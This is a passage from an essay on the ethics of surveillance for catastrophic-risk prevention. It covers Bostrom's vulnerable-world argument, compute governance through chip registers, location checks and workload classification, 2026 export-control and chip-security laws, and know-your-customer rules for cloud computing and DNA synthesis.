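But nobody knows whether those deaths will happen. If only the size of the disaster counts, a one-in-a-trillion chance of extinction is enough to justify suspending everyone's rights. If expected deaths count, a one-in-a-million chance of extinction counts as 8,000 deaths, which is well over the threshold for torture in the example. Neither result is believable, so the view needs a minimum probability as well as a minimum number of deaths, and the minimum probability is just as hard to set.

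One reasonable requirement is that somebody can describe the danger and give evidence for it, as police must when they ask a judge for a warrant. The threshold view would then permit drastic measures against a known plot to release a deadly virus, but it would give much less support to permanent monitoring to guard against inventions that nobody can yet describe. Bostrom's point about timing shows that waiting for evidence may sometimes mean acting too late.

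### Tyranny as a catastrophe

Dictatorships have usually ended, because rulers die, armies change sides or neighbours invade, but a worldwide regime that could monitor every conversation might last indefinitely. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) warns that governments might respond to dangerous AI by imposing intense surveillance and confining the technology to a trusted minority, which could entrench a totalitarian regime. The philosopher Toby Ord counts the permanent loss of humanity's potential as an existential catastrophe, even if people survive. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) points out that a stable regime of this kind would meet that definition.

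Tyranny therefore belongs in the same calculation. If a free civilisation is worth 100, a destroyed one 0 and a permanent tyranny 20, monitoring that lowers the risk of destruction by 4.5 percentage points gains 4.5 units. If it also raises the risk of permanent tyranny by 5 points, it loses 0.05 × 80, or 4 units. The net gain is 0.5, before counting what everyone loses by wearing the tag. If the chance of a black ball is 5 per cent instead of 10, the benefit halves to 2.25 and the result is a net loss of 1.75. These numbers are invented, but nobody has good enough evidence to rule out either result.

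Huemer's trillions of future lives can also support either side. One of his readers noted that a tyranny that halved the quality of 100 trillion future lives would be as bad as losing 50 trillion of them.

Bostrom acknowledges that building such a system risks "turnkey totalitarianism" even if nobody intends to use it that way. He replies that a careful project begun in calm times might *reduce* the risk of tyranny by forestalling a cruder system that a frightened government would otherwise rush to build. That could happen, but the careful project would also leave a working system for whoever takes power next, and its designers cannot choose who that will be.

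Repression may also create some of the people the monitors are looking for. Ćirković, in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, names this possibility after a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*, an astrophysicist who sees Red Guards beat her father to death and later invites aliens to invade Earth. A novel is not evidence about terrorists, and most victims of dictatorships never want to harm humanity. But Ćirković is right that the apocalyptic residual is not a fixed group, and Bostrom's case for surveillance would be weaker if surveillance enlarged it.

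### Few attackers, one defence and fewer odd ideas

Very few people want to kill everyone, and those who do may not be good at it. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money and trained scientists, and it sought nuclear and biological weapons. Its best-known attack, with nerve gas on the Tokyo subway in 1995, killed about a dozen people. The case shows that the motive exists, and that motive and money are not enough while the weapons are hard to make. This is a good reason to doubt that catastrophe is near, but it does not answer Huemer, who worries about a time when the weapons are easy to make. He argues that suicide and murder are also rare, but not rare enough to prevent catastrophe if everyone could destroy the world.

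Relying on one worldwide system creates a single point of failure. If the same software interprets everybody's recordings, anyone who finds a way to fool it can fool it everywhere, and would-be attackers have a strong reason to seek jobs as monitors. Several weaker safeguards can together stop more attacks than one strong one. Three independent barriers that each stop 90 per cent of attempts let through one in 1,000, while a single barrier that stops 99 per cent lets through one in 100. A government could keep the other barriers after building a panopticon, but it may find it hard to keep paying for vaccines and laboratory inspections once it believes it can see everything.

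Bostrom also expects that people who think everything they do is on record might become "blandly conventional". Unusual thinking is part of how people protect themselves, so losing it matters even if a duller culture seems minor compared with extinction. A biologist who wants to test a strange idea for a vaccine may have to handle a dangerous virus, and on camera her work could look much like an attack. If she drops the idea to avoid a visit from the police, the monitoring has made everyone a little less safe.

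### Less intrusive surveillance

In a talk on the future of surveillance, Garfinkel (2018) accepts that privacy and security involve trade-offs, but argues that technology can make them less severe. A police officer who suspects that a bag contains a bomb can search it and see everything inside, or leave it closed and learn nothing. With a well-trained sniffer dog, he learns whether there is a bomb and very little else. Bystanders can also hear whether the dog barked, so he cannot easily lie about the result.

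Software can sometimes do the same for data. Suppose someone robs three banks, and the police want to know which phones were near all of them. Traditionally they would collect tens of thousands of records from the phone masts and look for a number that appears at all three locations. Garfinkel describes a 2014 method that performs this search on encrypted records and reveals only the matching numbers. Another technique, a "zero-knowledge proof", would let an agency prove that it is following an approved rule without publishing details that criminals could use to evade it. Software is also easier to audit than thousands of analysts, and it has no personal motive to misuse the data. NSA staff looked up former girlfriends often enough to have a word for it, "LoveInt".

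These methods would have answered some of the complaints about the NSA's collection of phone records, since the agency would not have needed to hold everyone's. But they do not control what officials search for or make the rules for searching fair, even when they prove that officials followed those rules. A search that finds phones near three banks can just as easily find phones near three demonstrations.

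Garfinkel's methods are most useful when the authorities already know what they are looking for, which is a further difficulty if the aim is to stop black balls. A dog can find explosives because somebody has trained it on their smell, but nobody can train it to recognise a weapon that has not been invented. The panopticon has to monitor everything because it is supposed to protect people from unforeseen dangers.

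### Watching the scarce input

With many dangerous technologies, governments know what to monitor. Nielsen recounts that Ted Taylor, a leading American nuclear weapons designer, thought a crude bomb needed little more than a plutonium compound, ordinary explosives and a few things from a hardware shop. Governments cannot watch everyone who visits a hardware shop, but they do not need to, because nobody knows an easy way to make the plutonium compound, and states can track the few places that have it.

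People who disagree about Bostrom's hypothesis can agree on this kind of monitoring. It works best when an attacker needs the input, few people have an innocent use for it, and it is hard to make or hide. It gives officials little information about people who don't handle the input, so it would be of little use to a dictator. Bostrom recommends starting with such partial measures. For example, a few closely monitored companies could make DNA to order, so that not every laboratory needs its own synthesis machine, and suppliers could check who their customers are. Ćirković's proposal to map possible technologies in advance would help governments decide which inputs to watch. Whether they should watch advanced computer chips depends on how well the chips meet the same conditions.

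Bostrom warns that such measures cover only some dangers and may not last. Attackers can look for countries with weaker rules, and in biology the dangerous ingredient is increasingly information, which is much easier to copy than plutonium. Scarce inputs can also become easier to produce. For example, lasers may one day make it cheaper to enrich uranium, in smaller plants that are easier to hide. Bostrom would discourage that research, since slightly cheaper nuclear power doesn't seem worth making bombs easier to build.

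## Monitoring powerful computing resources

Advanced AI chips share some of the features that let governments track plutonium. To build a powerful AI system, a developer needs skilled people, data, algorithms and computing power, or "compute". In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) argue that compute is the easiest of these to govern, for four reasons.

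Large amounts of compute are detectable, because tens of thousands of chips fill a building that needs a great deal of electricity and cooling and is usually visible in satellite images. Compute is also excludable, since whoever holds a chip can stop others from using it, whereas anyone who has downloaded an algorithm can copy it for almost nothing. It is quantifiable, because inspectors can count chips and look up how fast each one runs. Finally, very few companies produce advanced chips. When the paper appeared, the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactured most of the world's advanced AI chips, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML could build, and Nvidia had over 90 per cent of the market for designing them.

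Unlike plutonium, chips have many innocent uses, and nearly everyone who trains an AI model does so for a lawful purpose. Sastry and colleagues therefore propose monitoring only very large quantities of computing power. They estimate that AI chips for data centres were about one in 400,000 of all chips made in 2022, so rules about them can exempt phones and laptops. In 2023 the American government chose a threshold of 10²⁶ operations (single calculations, such as one multiplication) for training a model. Buying that much compute from a cloud company would have cost at least $100 million at the time.

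Another difference is that every bomb needs its own plutonium, whereas a model needs a lot of compute only for training. People can then run copies of it on far fewer chips. If the developer publishes the model's weights, the numbers set during training, nobody can take them back. Monitoring compute can therefore reveal a dangerous model while somebody is building it, but will often miss the people who use it later.

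### Registers and location checks

The simplest kind of monitoring is a register of who has advanced chips. Manufacturers and sellers would report each transfer, and auditors could compare the entries with what buyers hold. The work of complying would fall on the chip trade and on companies that buy in bulk. The regulator would learn how many chips a company has, and so roughly how large a model it could train, but not what the company does with them.

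A register might also reduce tension between countries. During the Cold War, Americans overestimated the number of Soviet missiles, which created pressure to build more American ones. A government that knows how many chips its rival has may be less likely to overestimate the threat, though it may also discover that it is behind and try harder to catch up.

An international register is still a proposal, but governments have begun to collect some of the information it would contain. Malaysia's trade minister said in November 2026 that data centres there will have to disclose their chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). The new American rule on data centres abroad requires a licence to ship advanced chips to Malaysia and four other countries. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced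 AI Chips* (2026) explains that American companies receiving chips there are exempt but must report every month.

Smugglers do not report chip shipments honestly. Typically, a shell company legally imports chips into a third country, relabels them, ships them to China and then disappears. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* cites a Financial Times investigation that found $1 billion worth of Nvidia chips had secretly reached China in three months.

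A location check could expose this. A trusted server at a known place sends a signal to the chip, which replies with cryptographic proof of its identity, and the server times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, which covers 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If the reply arrives within five milliseconds, the signal has travelled at most 1,500 kilometres round trip, so the chip is no more than 750 kilometres away. A chip that replies this quickly to a server in Kuala Lumpur cannot be in Shenzhen, about 2,500 kilometres away. A slow reply is much weaker evidence of the chip's location, because a busy network can also delay it.

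The CAIS Action Fund, which campaigns for these checks, says they protect privacy "without enabling government surveillance". That is fair for chips in data centres, where a check reveals where the machines are, but not what they are computing. Disclosing a location matters more to an army or a company with a secret site. It would also matter much more if the checks spread to chips in people's homes, since the location of a home computer is usually the location of its owner.

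Location checks can also miss the activity that worries officials. Associated Press' *Trump Administration Moves to Block China from Indirect Access* (2026) reports that American officials suspect the Singapore company Megaspeed of diverting Nvidia chips to China. A location check might detect that. But the company also sold Chinese customers computing power from chips in Southeast Asia, and those chips would pass every location check because they were where they were supposed to be.

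### Reports of large clusters and training runs

Another approach is to make developers report what they are doing. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, issued in October 2023, told companies to report where their largest clusters were and how much computing power each had. Developers also had to notify the government of training runs above 10²⁶ operations and share the results of their safety tests. The threshold was 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences, because a specialised model trained with much less compute might still help somebody design a biological weapon.

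The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if it was trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the general American threshold. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks, assess and reduce the risks, and report serious incidents. The developer can argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission can change the threshold as technology develops.

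These reports reveal less about a company's work than an inspection would, since the developer does not have to hand over its code or data, but they can still reveal trade secrets. Competitors who learn the size of a training run know how much they would have to spend to catch up. Sastry and colleagues warn that a regulator with such figures from every leading developer would be an unusually attractive target for spies, and that an official who left to work for a competitor could also do damage.

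Self-reporting also depends on honesty. Tax authorities audit some returns because a few people would otherwise lie, and an AI regulator would similarly need a way to check that a company that reports no large training run is telling the truth.

### What a cloud company can tell

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist et al., 2024) proposes that companies that rent out computing power do much of this checking. A cloud company already knows who is paying, which chips the customer has and for how long. It also measures electricity use and network traffic to keep its machines running, but it normally cannot inspect the customer's code or data.

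The billing records alone set an upper limit on what a customer could have trained:

most operations possible = number of chips × top speed of each × time rented

Suppose a university rents 1,000 chips for 30 days, and each can do 10¹⁵ operations a second, about the top speed of Nvidia's H100. There are roughly 2.6 million seconds in 30 days, so the university could do at most 2.6 × 10²⁴ operations. That is less than 3 per cent of 10²⁶, so someone looking for a run of that size doesn't need to know anything more about the university's research.

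For larger customers, the company can try to work out what kind of job the chips are doing, which Heim and colleagues call "workload classification". In training, thousands of chips work at a fairly constant rate and exchange little data with the internet, while a cluster that runs a finished model for the public exchanges data with it all the time. Heim and colleagues cite software that used technical measurements to distinguish ten types of AI model with 95 per cent accuracy. They warn that even a 5 per cent error rate may be too high if each mistake could mean reporting an innocent customer to a regulator.

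Later experiments did better. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, took nine readings a second, including power draw and temperature, from chips that were training models, running them or doing unrelated work such as mining cryptocurrency. When nobody disguised their work, the software recognised 98.9 per cent of training runs and mistook 3.06 per cent of other jobs for training. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a probe around the power cables of a single chip and used five-second recordings to distinguish between training, running a model and non-AI work with 97 per cent accuracy. Both pairs found some disguised training harder to detect, though disguising it also slowed it down.

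Rahman and Tajdari call their method privacy-preserving because the readings contain no code or data, and that seems right at one set of readings a second. But Gargiulo and Kulp cite other research that uncovered a model's design from physical signals, and work that reconstructed users' text from traces of a model's internal activity. How much privacy a customer loses therefore depends on how detailed the measurements are and what is kept. A monitor that deletes its readings and stores only the word "training" is much less intrusive than one that archives detailed recordings.

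Who sees the results also matters. Heim and colleagues suggest that cloud companies report to the government only when they have reasonable grounds to suspect a violation. This keeps most information from officials but leaves it with companies such as Google, which build AI models themselves. A small developer may worry more about a cloud company that competes with it than about the government. Where a developer owns its data centre, there is no independent cloud company to report violations, and a regulator would need inspectors or whistleblowers to check what the developer says.

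### Verification built into the chip

The hardware could provide some of the evidence. Sastry and colleagues discuss chips that keep a cryptographically signed log of their work, which the owner could later show to an inspector. Other chips could be limited to connecting with a set number of others, or could carry a digital licence and slow down or stop when it expires. In the most drastic version, several parties would have to approve a large training run before the chips would start, much as some nuclear weapons require more than one authorised person to unlock them. Sastry and colleagues call these ideas "highly speculative" and do not claim that they would work.

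In principle, a log could reveal less than any of the other methods. With the right cryptography, an inspector might learn only whether the owner had obeyed a rule, just as a police officer with a sniffer dog learns only whether a bag contains explosives. Nuclear inspectors have developed similar devices that confirm facts about a warhead without exposing its design.

An off switch applies to everyone who buys the chip, including a hospital that will never train a large model, and a hacker who took control of the switch could shut down the hospital's computers. On the republican view of freedom, whoever can use the switch without having to justify doing so dominates everyone who relies on the chips. A government could require a log without requiring a switch, so a good argument for the log is not enough to justify the switch.

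In March 2026, a US House committee voted 42 to 0 for a version of the Chip Security Act, an anti-smuggling bill, that would not force companies to add tracking technology or remote shut-off to their chips, according to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026). The original Senate bill would have required built-in location checks within 180 days and a government study of other mechanisms, including workload verification, according to PolicyRisk's *Chip Security Act*. The Commerce Secretary could then have made those mechanisms compulsory without another vote in Congress, extending the law from checking where chips are to checking what they compute.

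### What the law requires

Some of these measures had become law by early December 2026, and governments had abandoned others.

| Measure | Status | Main requirement |
|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 | Revoked January 2025 | Report large clusters and runs above 10²⁶ operations |
| US AI Diffusion Rule | Published January 2025, never enforced, rescinded November 2026 | Licences for chip exports, depending on the country |
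| US remote-access rule | In force since November 2026 | Licence to supply data centres that give restricted companies a lot of compute |
| US Chip Security Act | Before Congress | Track advanced chips sent abroad |
| EU AI Act | Duties apply from August 2025, enforcement from August 2026, under the Act as adopted | Notify the Commission of models above 10²⁵ operations |
| China's additions to its export catalogue | Draft | Ban or license exports of 23 AI technologies |
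| China's interim register | In force since October 2026 | Register exports of those technologies |

The Chip Security Act is close to passing. It would make the Commerce Department require either location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips sent abroad. In November the Trump administration had not endorsed the Act or the two other chip bills in the Senate's version of the annual defence bill, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). On 3 December the last senator whose approval the bills needed agreed to include them in the final text, as Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*.

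That week Nvidia said it would require "neoclouds" (newer companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to install software that can report the chips' location for American government audits. Customers could therefore be tracked before Congress has set any limits on tracking.

The remote-access rule applies above 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure of chip speed that the department adds up across linked data centres. National Law Review notes that the rule can also apply to chips installed long ago if the use of their computing power changes. Data centres that already serve restricted companies above the threshold have 90 days to obtain a licence, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026).

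The threshold equals about 750 H100 chips. Heim and colleagues assume that chips run at about a third of their top speed during training. At that rate, a cluster of this size would need more than ten years to complete 10²⁶ operations. The rule therefore applies to clusters far too small for the training runs that Biden's order covered. It does not require monitoring every medium-sized customer's work, because it depends on the customer's country rather than on how dangerous its model is.

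It is uncertain whether the department had the authority to issue the rule. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the department had previously advised that renting out computing power was not subject to its export regulations, and it had supported a bill to extend its powers. Anyone who worries about arbitrary power has reason to want Congress to settle the matter.

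China's draft rules on technology exports cover computing clusters, chip designs, AI agents and large models, and would ban some exports and require a licence for others, according to Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026). One provision covers core technology for models that are trained on "important data" and either have at least two trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) or rank among the world's top ten on certain measures. Open-source technology that is already public would be exempt, as The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) reports.

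Until the final list takes effect, exporters must register transfers of all listed technologies. No earlier revision of the catalogue came with such a register, and ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) suggests that Beijing wants better data before it decides what to license. The register shows officials which Chinese companies are passing technology to foreigners, but it does not monitor training inside China.

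### From a security claim to a case for monitoring

The five steps of the earlier argument for a restriction are easiest to apply to a specific measure. Suppose a law requires cloud companies to record the use of any cluster large enough for a run of 10²⁶ operations, classify the work done on it, and tell a regulator if a customer seems to be training a large model without declaring it.

At step 1, supporters of monitoring chips appeal to at least two goods. One is protection from attacks or accidents involving powerful AI. China's commerce ministry says its draft would help keep AI under human control and stop criminals from using it against critical infrastructure. The other is national advantage. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, defended the Chip Security Act partly as a way to safeguard American leadership in chips, according to Asianet Newsable's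 *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*. Protection from attacks is plainly a matter of people's security, but those who want to preserve a lead in chips still have to show whom that lead protects.

If the purpose is to protect lives, security has great weight at step 2, but the later steps still apply. Step 3 is harder because a record of a training run does not protect anyone by itself. Monitoring protects people only if large runs are more dangerous than small ones, the monitor finds undeclared large runs, and someone can stop a dangerous run in time.

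Sastry and colleagues argue reasonably that large training runs are riskier when the models are general-purpose, because new abilities tend to appear first in the models with the most compute. Specialised models are an exception. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, used less than 10²³ operations, a thousandth of the 2023 threshold. Heim and colleagues noted that Biden's order specified no way to verify developers' reports, and that the government would need new legal powers to halt a training run, so officials could have learned about a dangerous run without being able to stop it.

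Monitoring computing resources is also too new to have a list of past successes to examine, unlike the NSA's collection of phone records, so its benefit can only be forecast. A government could improve the forecast by running known kinds of jobs on clusters whose owners had agreed to the test, and counting how many the cloud companies classified correctly.

At step 4, the proposed law does better than some alternatives, such as sending every reading to the government, which would reveal much more about customers. The government does not need the readings if cloud companies can find undeclared runs just as well. The law could be narrower still if companies used billing records to exclude most customers, asked the rest what they were doing, and classified a job only when the answer seemed doubtful.

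The CAIS Action Fund adds that monitoring can be the less restrictive option, because officials who can verify where chips are can approve exports that they would otherwise have to forbid. This is a good argument if governments relax their bans in return, but they may not. The AI Overwatch Act, which accompanies the Chip Security Act in Congress, would block sales of some of Nvidia's best chips to China for at least 18 months, according to Eastland.

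### How many alarms would be false

Whether the law is proportionate, at step 5, depends partly on how many innocent customers it would trouble. Suppose there are 1,000 large clusters and five of them are hosting undeclared runs. With the error rates of the imaginary search for terrorists (99 per cent of targets caught and 0.1 per cent of everyone else wrongly flagged), a search of the clusters would find all or nearly all of the five runs and produce about one false alarm:

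true alarms = 5 × 0.99 ≈ 5

false alarms = 995 × 0.001 ≈ 1

The search for terrorists produced far more false alarms because plotters were so much rarer than undeclared runs are here.

Actual tests are less accurate than this, and a lower threshold would cover far more clusters. The table also applies Rahman and Tajdari's error rates and adds a case in which the regulator must search 100,000 smaller clusters for 100 undeclared runs.

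| Clusters and undeclared runs | Test | True alarms | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 clusters, 5 runs | Imaginary | 5 | 1 |
| 1,000 clusters, 5 runs | Rahman and Tajdari | 5 | 30 |
| 100,000 clusters, 100 runs | Imaginary | 99 | 100 |
| 100,000 clusters, 100 runs | Rahman and Tajdari | 99 | 3,057 |

With 1,000 clusters and the more realistic test, only one alarm in seven is genuine. That may still be acceptable if inspectors just ask the 35 companies to explain what they were doing. The 30 innocent ones would lose some time and might have to disclose a confidential project, but nobody would go to prison. If an alarm automatically cut off the customer's chips, however, those 30 companies would have to stop work.

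If billing records showed that 700 of the clusters could not have completed a run of the relevant size, the test would have to examine only the other 300, and false alarms would fall from 30 to nine.

Rahman and Tajdari's figures come from experiments with at most eight chips, so they may not hold for clusters of 50,000. The figures in the table are also based on one verdict per cluster. If the software gave a new verdict every day, an honest customer would face a false alarm on about 11 days a year. A regulator could wait for several alarms in a row before acting, but that would not help a laboratory whose unusual simulations look like training every time.

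The software also detects only training, which is usually innocent, so somebody still has to check whether the customer declared the run and whether the model is dangerous. A search of known clusters cannot find a run on smuggled, unregistered chips, so classification depends on the cruder forms of monitoring.

### When the threshold no longer fits

Developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less compute. Suppose the amount needed for some dangerous ability halves every year. If it takes 10²⁶ operations today, it will take about 10²³ in ten years, and a run that cost $100 million will cost about $100,000, even if the price of compute doesn't fall. Regulators would then have to choose between a threshold too high to cover such runs and one low enough to cover thousands of universities and small companies.

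Sastry and colleagues reply that the most capable models will probably continue to need the most compute, so regulators can still monitor them. This is a good reply if the main danger comes from having a *more* powerful model than anyone else, since only the most capable models pose that danger. It does not help if the danger comes from an absolute level of ability, such as being able to design a virus that could kill millions of people. That ability would be just as dangerous ten years later, when it had become cheap to obtain.

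In that case, monitoring mainly gives people time to prepare. For some years only a few companies can build a model with the dangerous ability, and governments know who they are. Those years are valuable if people use them to develop vaccines, repair vulnerable software and improve the screening of DNA orders, but much less so if everybody assumes the monitoring will work forever.

A lower threshold would also weaken the case at step 5. Searching 100,000 clusters would produce 3,057 false alarms, and inspectors would need nearly 60 years of combined working time to spend a week on each. The people they questioned would include scientists and small businesses without legal departments. This monitoring would fall far short of the universal surveillance Bostrom imagined, but it would extend well beyond a few rich companies.

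Critics fear this expansion, and some think it has already been attempted. When the Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule, an Nvidia vice president complained that it would control technology "already widely available in mainstream gaming PCs and consumer hardware" (FedScoop, *Biden administration unveils export controls on AI models, chips*). Nvidia had sales to protect, and the administration said the rule was about advanced chips and models. But Sastry and colleagues accept the underlying worry. They say nothing fundamental about the technology prevents training large models on many linked gaming chips, although in 2024 nobody could do it across large numbers of scattered machines.

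Monitoring could also concentrate power. A government that knows what every developer is training, and can withhold compute from any of them, could favour companies that support it. Large companies might lobby for rules that smaller competitors cannot afford to follow. A high threshold helps small companies by exempting them, but it does little to prevent government favouritism, because officials can still put pressure on every developer they supervise, even if there are only ten.

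Sastry and colleagues propose exempting small-scale computing, limiting what regulators may ask for, letting companies challenge decisions in court, and reviewing thresholds at least once a year. They would also reserve compute controls for harms too large to compensate for afterwards. These conditions are sensible, and the annual review is especially important because a fixed threshold can end up covering too much or too little. In 2026 Alibaba announced plans for models with five to ten trillion parameters, so China's proposed threshold of two trillion may soon cover many ordinary products.

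An annual review could also lower a threshold gradually without anybody asking whether the original justification still applies. At 10²⁶ operations, a government can say that it is monitoring a handful of companies that spend $100 million on a single project. If it lowers the threshold to 10²³, a doctoral student who wants to rent a cluster may be above it. The government should then weigh her privacy and the much smaller chance that she is building anything dangerous.

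## Know-your-customer rules for technology

Nobody can weigh the student's privacy against the danger of her cluster without knowing who she is. Know-your-customer (KYC) rules require the company she rents from to identify its customers, judge how risky they are, monitor what they do and report anything suspicious. Banks have worked this way for decades, and most plans to extend KYC to technology copy the banking rules.

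### How a bank checks a customer

Suppose a woman wants to open an account for her import business. The bank checks her details and the company's against official registers. It then looks for the "beneficial owners", the people who really own or control the company, because criminals often hide behind companies that do no business of their own. Under American rules, a beneficial owner is anyone who holds at least 25 per cent of a company or has substantial control over it. The bank then rates the risk and asks more questions if it is high. Once the account is open, the bank monitors it and reports suspicious activity to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), an office of the US Treasury. American law forbids the bank to tell her about such a report.

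*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) uses banking rules as a model for regulating the rental of computing power, but those rules have had problems. From 1972 to 1985, American regulators did not enforce the reporting rules, and few banks complied. A $500,000 penalty for the Bank of Boston then led to a sharp rise in reports, but also to more evasion. Banks had to report transactions of more than $10,000 in a day, so some customers split large sums between several days or accounts. This practice, called "structuring", is now itself a crime.

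### What the banks' checks have achieved

Financial institutions spent an estimated $274 billion complying with rules against financial crime in 2022, nearly $41 billion of it in the United States, according to figures that Egan and Heim cite. FinCEN, the office that receives the American institutions' reports, had a budget of $229 million for 2024, so those institutions were spending well over $100 for every dollar of its budget. When a government can pass almost the whole cost of a security measure on to others, it has little incentive to find out whether the measure works.

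In *Anti-money laundering* (2020), the researcher Ronald Pol estimated that anti-money-laundering rules help authorities intercept about $3 billion of the $3 trillion that criminals make each year, or 0.1 per cent. In a passage quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The Anti-Money Laundering Fraud* (2021), he put the cost to banks and other businesses at more than $300 billion, a hundred times what the authorities recover.

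These figures are rough, and Pol himself calls the data "poorly validated" in the abstract reproduced in Climateer Investing's *Anti-money laundering* (2021). A more basic objection is that recovered money is the wrong thing to count, because it leaves out the crimes the rules prevent. A lock on a shop door is useful even though it recovers no stolen goods. On Pol's figures, the rules would have to prevent about $297 billion of harm a year to pay for themselves. If each dollar of criminal income does a dollar of harm, they would have to reduce crime for profit by about a tenth, which is possible, but nobody has shown that they do.

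Pol (2018) acknowledges in *Uncomfortable truths* that seizures are only an "interim proxy" for what matters. In *Anti-money laundering*, he objects that the modern system has had no specific, measurable objectives for reducing crime since it began in 1990, so its defenders have no better figures to offer. More cautious reviewers agree with much of this. In *Anti-Money Laundering*, Judge and Kashyap (2024) find the American system complicated, expensive and seemingly far from effective, though they say its efficacy is hard to measure and want to improve it rather than abolish it. *The Global Anti-Financial Crime System is Broken*, from the British security think tank RUSI, notes that financial crime persists even as banks report more and more.

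The rules also keep some people out of banking, either because banks turn them away or because they never apply. A refugee without a passport can fail an identity check despite having done nothing wrong. *Why anti-money laundering policies are failing*, published by the free-market foundation ECAEF, argues that the rules burden the people they are supposed to protect.

KYC in banking has run for thirty years and produced millions of reports, but no one knows how much crime it prevents. This does not show that it is useless. The fact that banks already check their customers is a good argument that technology companies could do the same, but a poor argument that the checks would make people safer.

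### Renting computing power

Egan and Heim would apply KYC only to customers who rent enough computing power to train a leading AI model. They suggested starting at the amount used for GPT-4 or Claude 2, two of the best models of 2023. Training GPT-4 cost an estimated $50 million, so the rule would have affected very few customers.

Those few companies might have to prove that they legally exist, list their directors, and give the dates of birth, nationalities, home addresses and government identity numbers of their owners and key staff. They would also describe in general terms what they wanted the computing power for. The cloud company would check these details and keep records, but it would not need to see the customer's code or data. It could track each customer's total use from its bills, with warnings at 50 and 80 per cent of the threshold. Egan and Heim expect few customers to approach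 the threshold by accident, since most use either far less or far more.

Some supporters of know-your-customer rules for cloud companies prefer them to banning Chinese customers altogether. A seller cannot take back a chip once it has left the country, but a cloud company can cut off a customer at any time.

The US Department of Commerce's plan was much broader. Its Bureau of Industry and Security proposed the rule *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024) in January of that year, mainly to counter foreign hackers, who rent American servers, attack from them, and move to new ones before investigators can trace them. A hacker needs only a cheap server, so a $50 million threshold would have been useless, and the proposal covered even free trial accounts.

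Cloud companies would have had to collect every customer's name, address, source of payment, email address, telephone number and internet address. They would have had to verify only foreigners' identities, but they could not have known who was foreign without asking everybody. The department left out national identity numbers, which it considered unnecessary and too burdensome to check. A separate part of the rule would have required companies to tell the department when a foreigner used their machines to train a large AI model that could help with cyberattacks.

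The proposal did not become law, according to AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in a database of AI laws. President Trump revoked one of the two executive orders behind the proposal in January 2025. Congress has since considered other approaches. In January 2026 the House voted 369 to 22 to let the Commerce Department regulate remote access to controlled technology, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act to Limit Adversaries' Remote Access* (2026), but the bill is still not law. *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026) describes a milder bill from June that would let cloud companies report suspected misuse voluntarily.

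American export controls now include KYC requirements. A rule in the Federal Register (2026) allows certain chips to be exported to China only if the recipient uses "rigorous" KYC procedures to prevent unauthorised remote access. The November rule on data centres abroad also relies on customer checks, which focus more on nationality and ownership than on signs of bad intentions.

### Ordering DNA

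A biologist can buy a gene by sending a manufacturer its sequence, the order of the chemical "letters" in the DNA. The fear is that somebody will buy the parts of a dangerous virus. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Understanding and Implementing Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening Policies in the US* describes two checks. The manufacturer compares the sequence with a list of "sequences of concern" and assesses whether the customer is legitimate. Both checks are necessary because a vaccine laboratory and a terrorist may want the same gene.

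The industry began these checks voluntarily. The Scientist's *Biotechs Bolster Biosecurity to Safeguard the Future of Nucleic Acid Sequencing* reports that in 2009 leading manufacturers formed a consortium whose members agreed to screen orders and customers, keep records and alert the authorities to worrying requests.

In April 2024 the White House required researchers with federal life-science grants to buy synthetic DNA, and machines for making it, only from suppliers that screen, according to *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, a page from ASPR in the US health department. Suppliers also had to report suspicious orders to the FBI, according to *White House publishes framework for Nucleic Acid Screening*. Stricter checks were due in October 2026. According to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, manufacturers would then examine every stretch of 50 letters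 and look for orders split into harmless-looking pieces that a customer could join together, which is the biological version of structuring.

But in May 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to revise or replace the framework, and ASPR still promises on its page an update once the new one is available. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Recommendations to OSTP for Gene Synthesis Screening Framework* (2025) urged Congress to support screening outside federally funded research too. In June 2026 scientists, security experts and former White House officials called in GEN's *Open Letter* (2026) for mandatory screening. The European Commission had proposed mandatory screening for the EU in its Biotech Act in December 2025.

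The gap outside federally funded research matters because somebody planning an attack with his own money can look for a manufacturer that does not screen. Scientists with federal grants mostly work at institutions that already know who they are and what they are doing.

### Access to AI models

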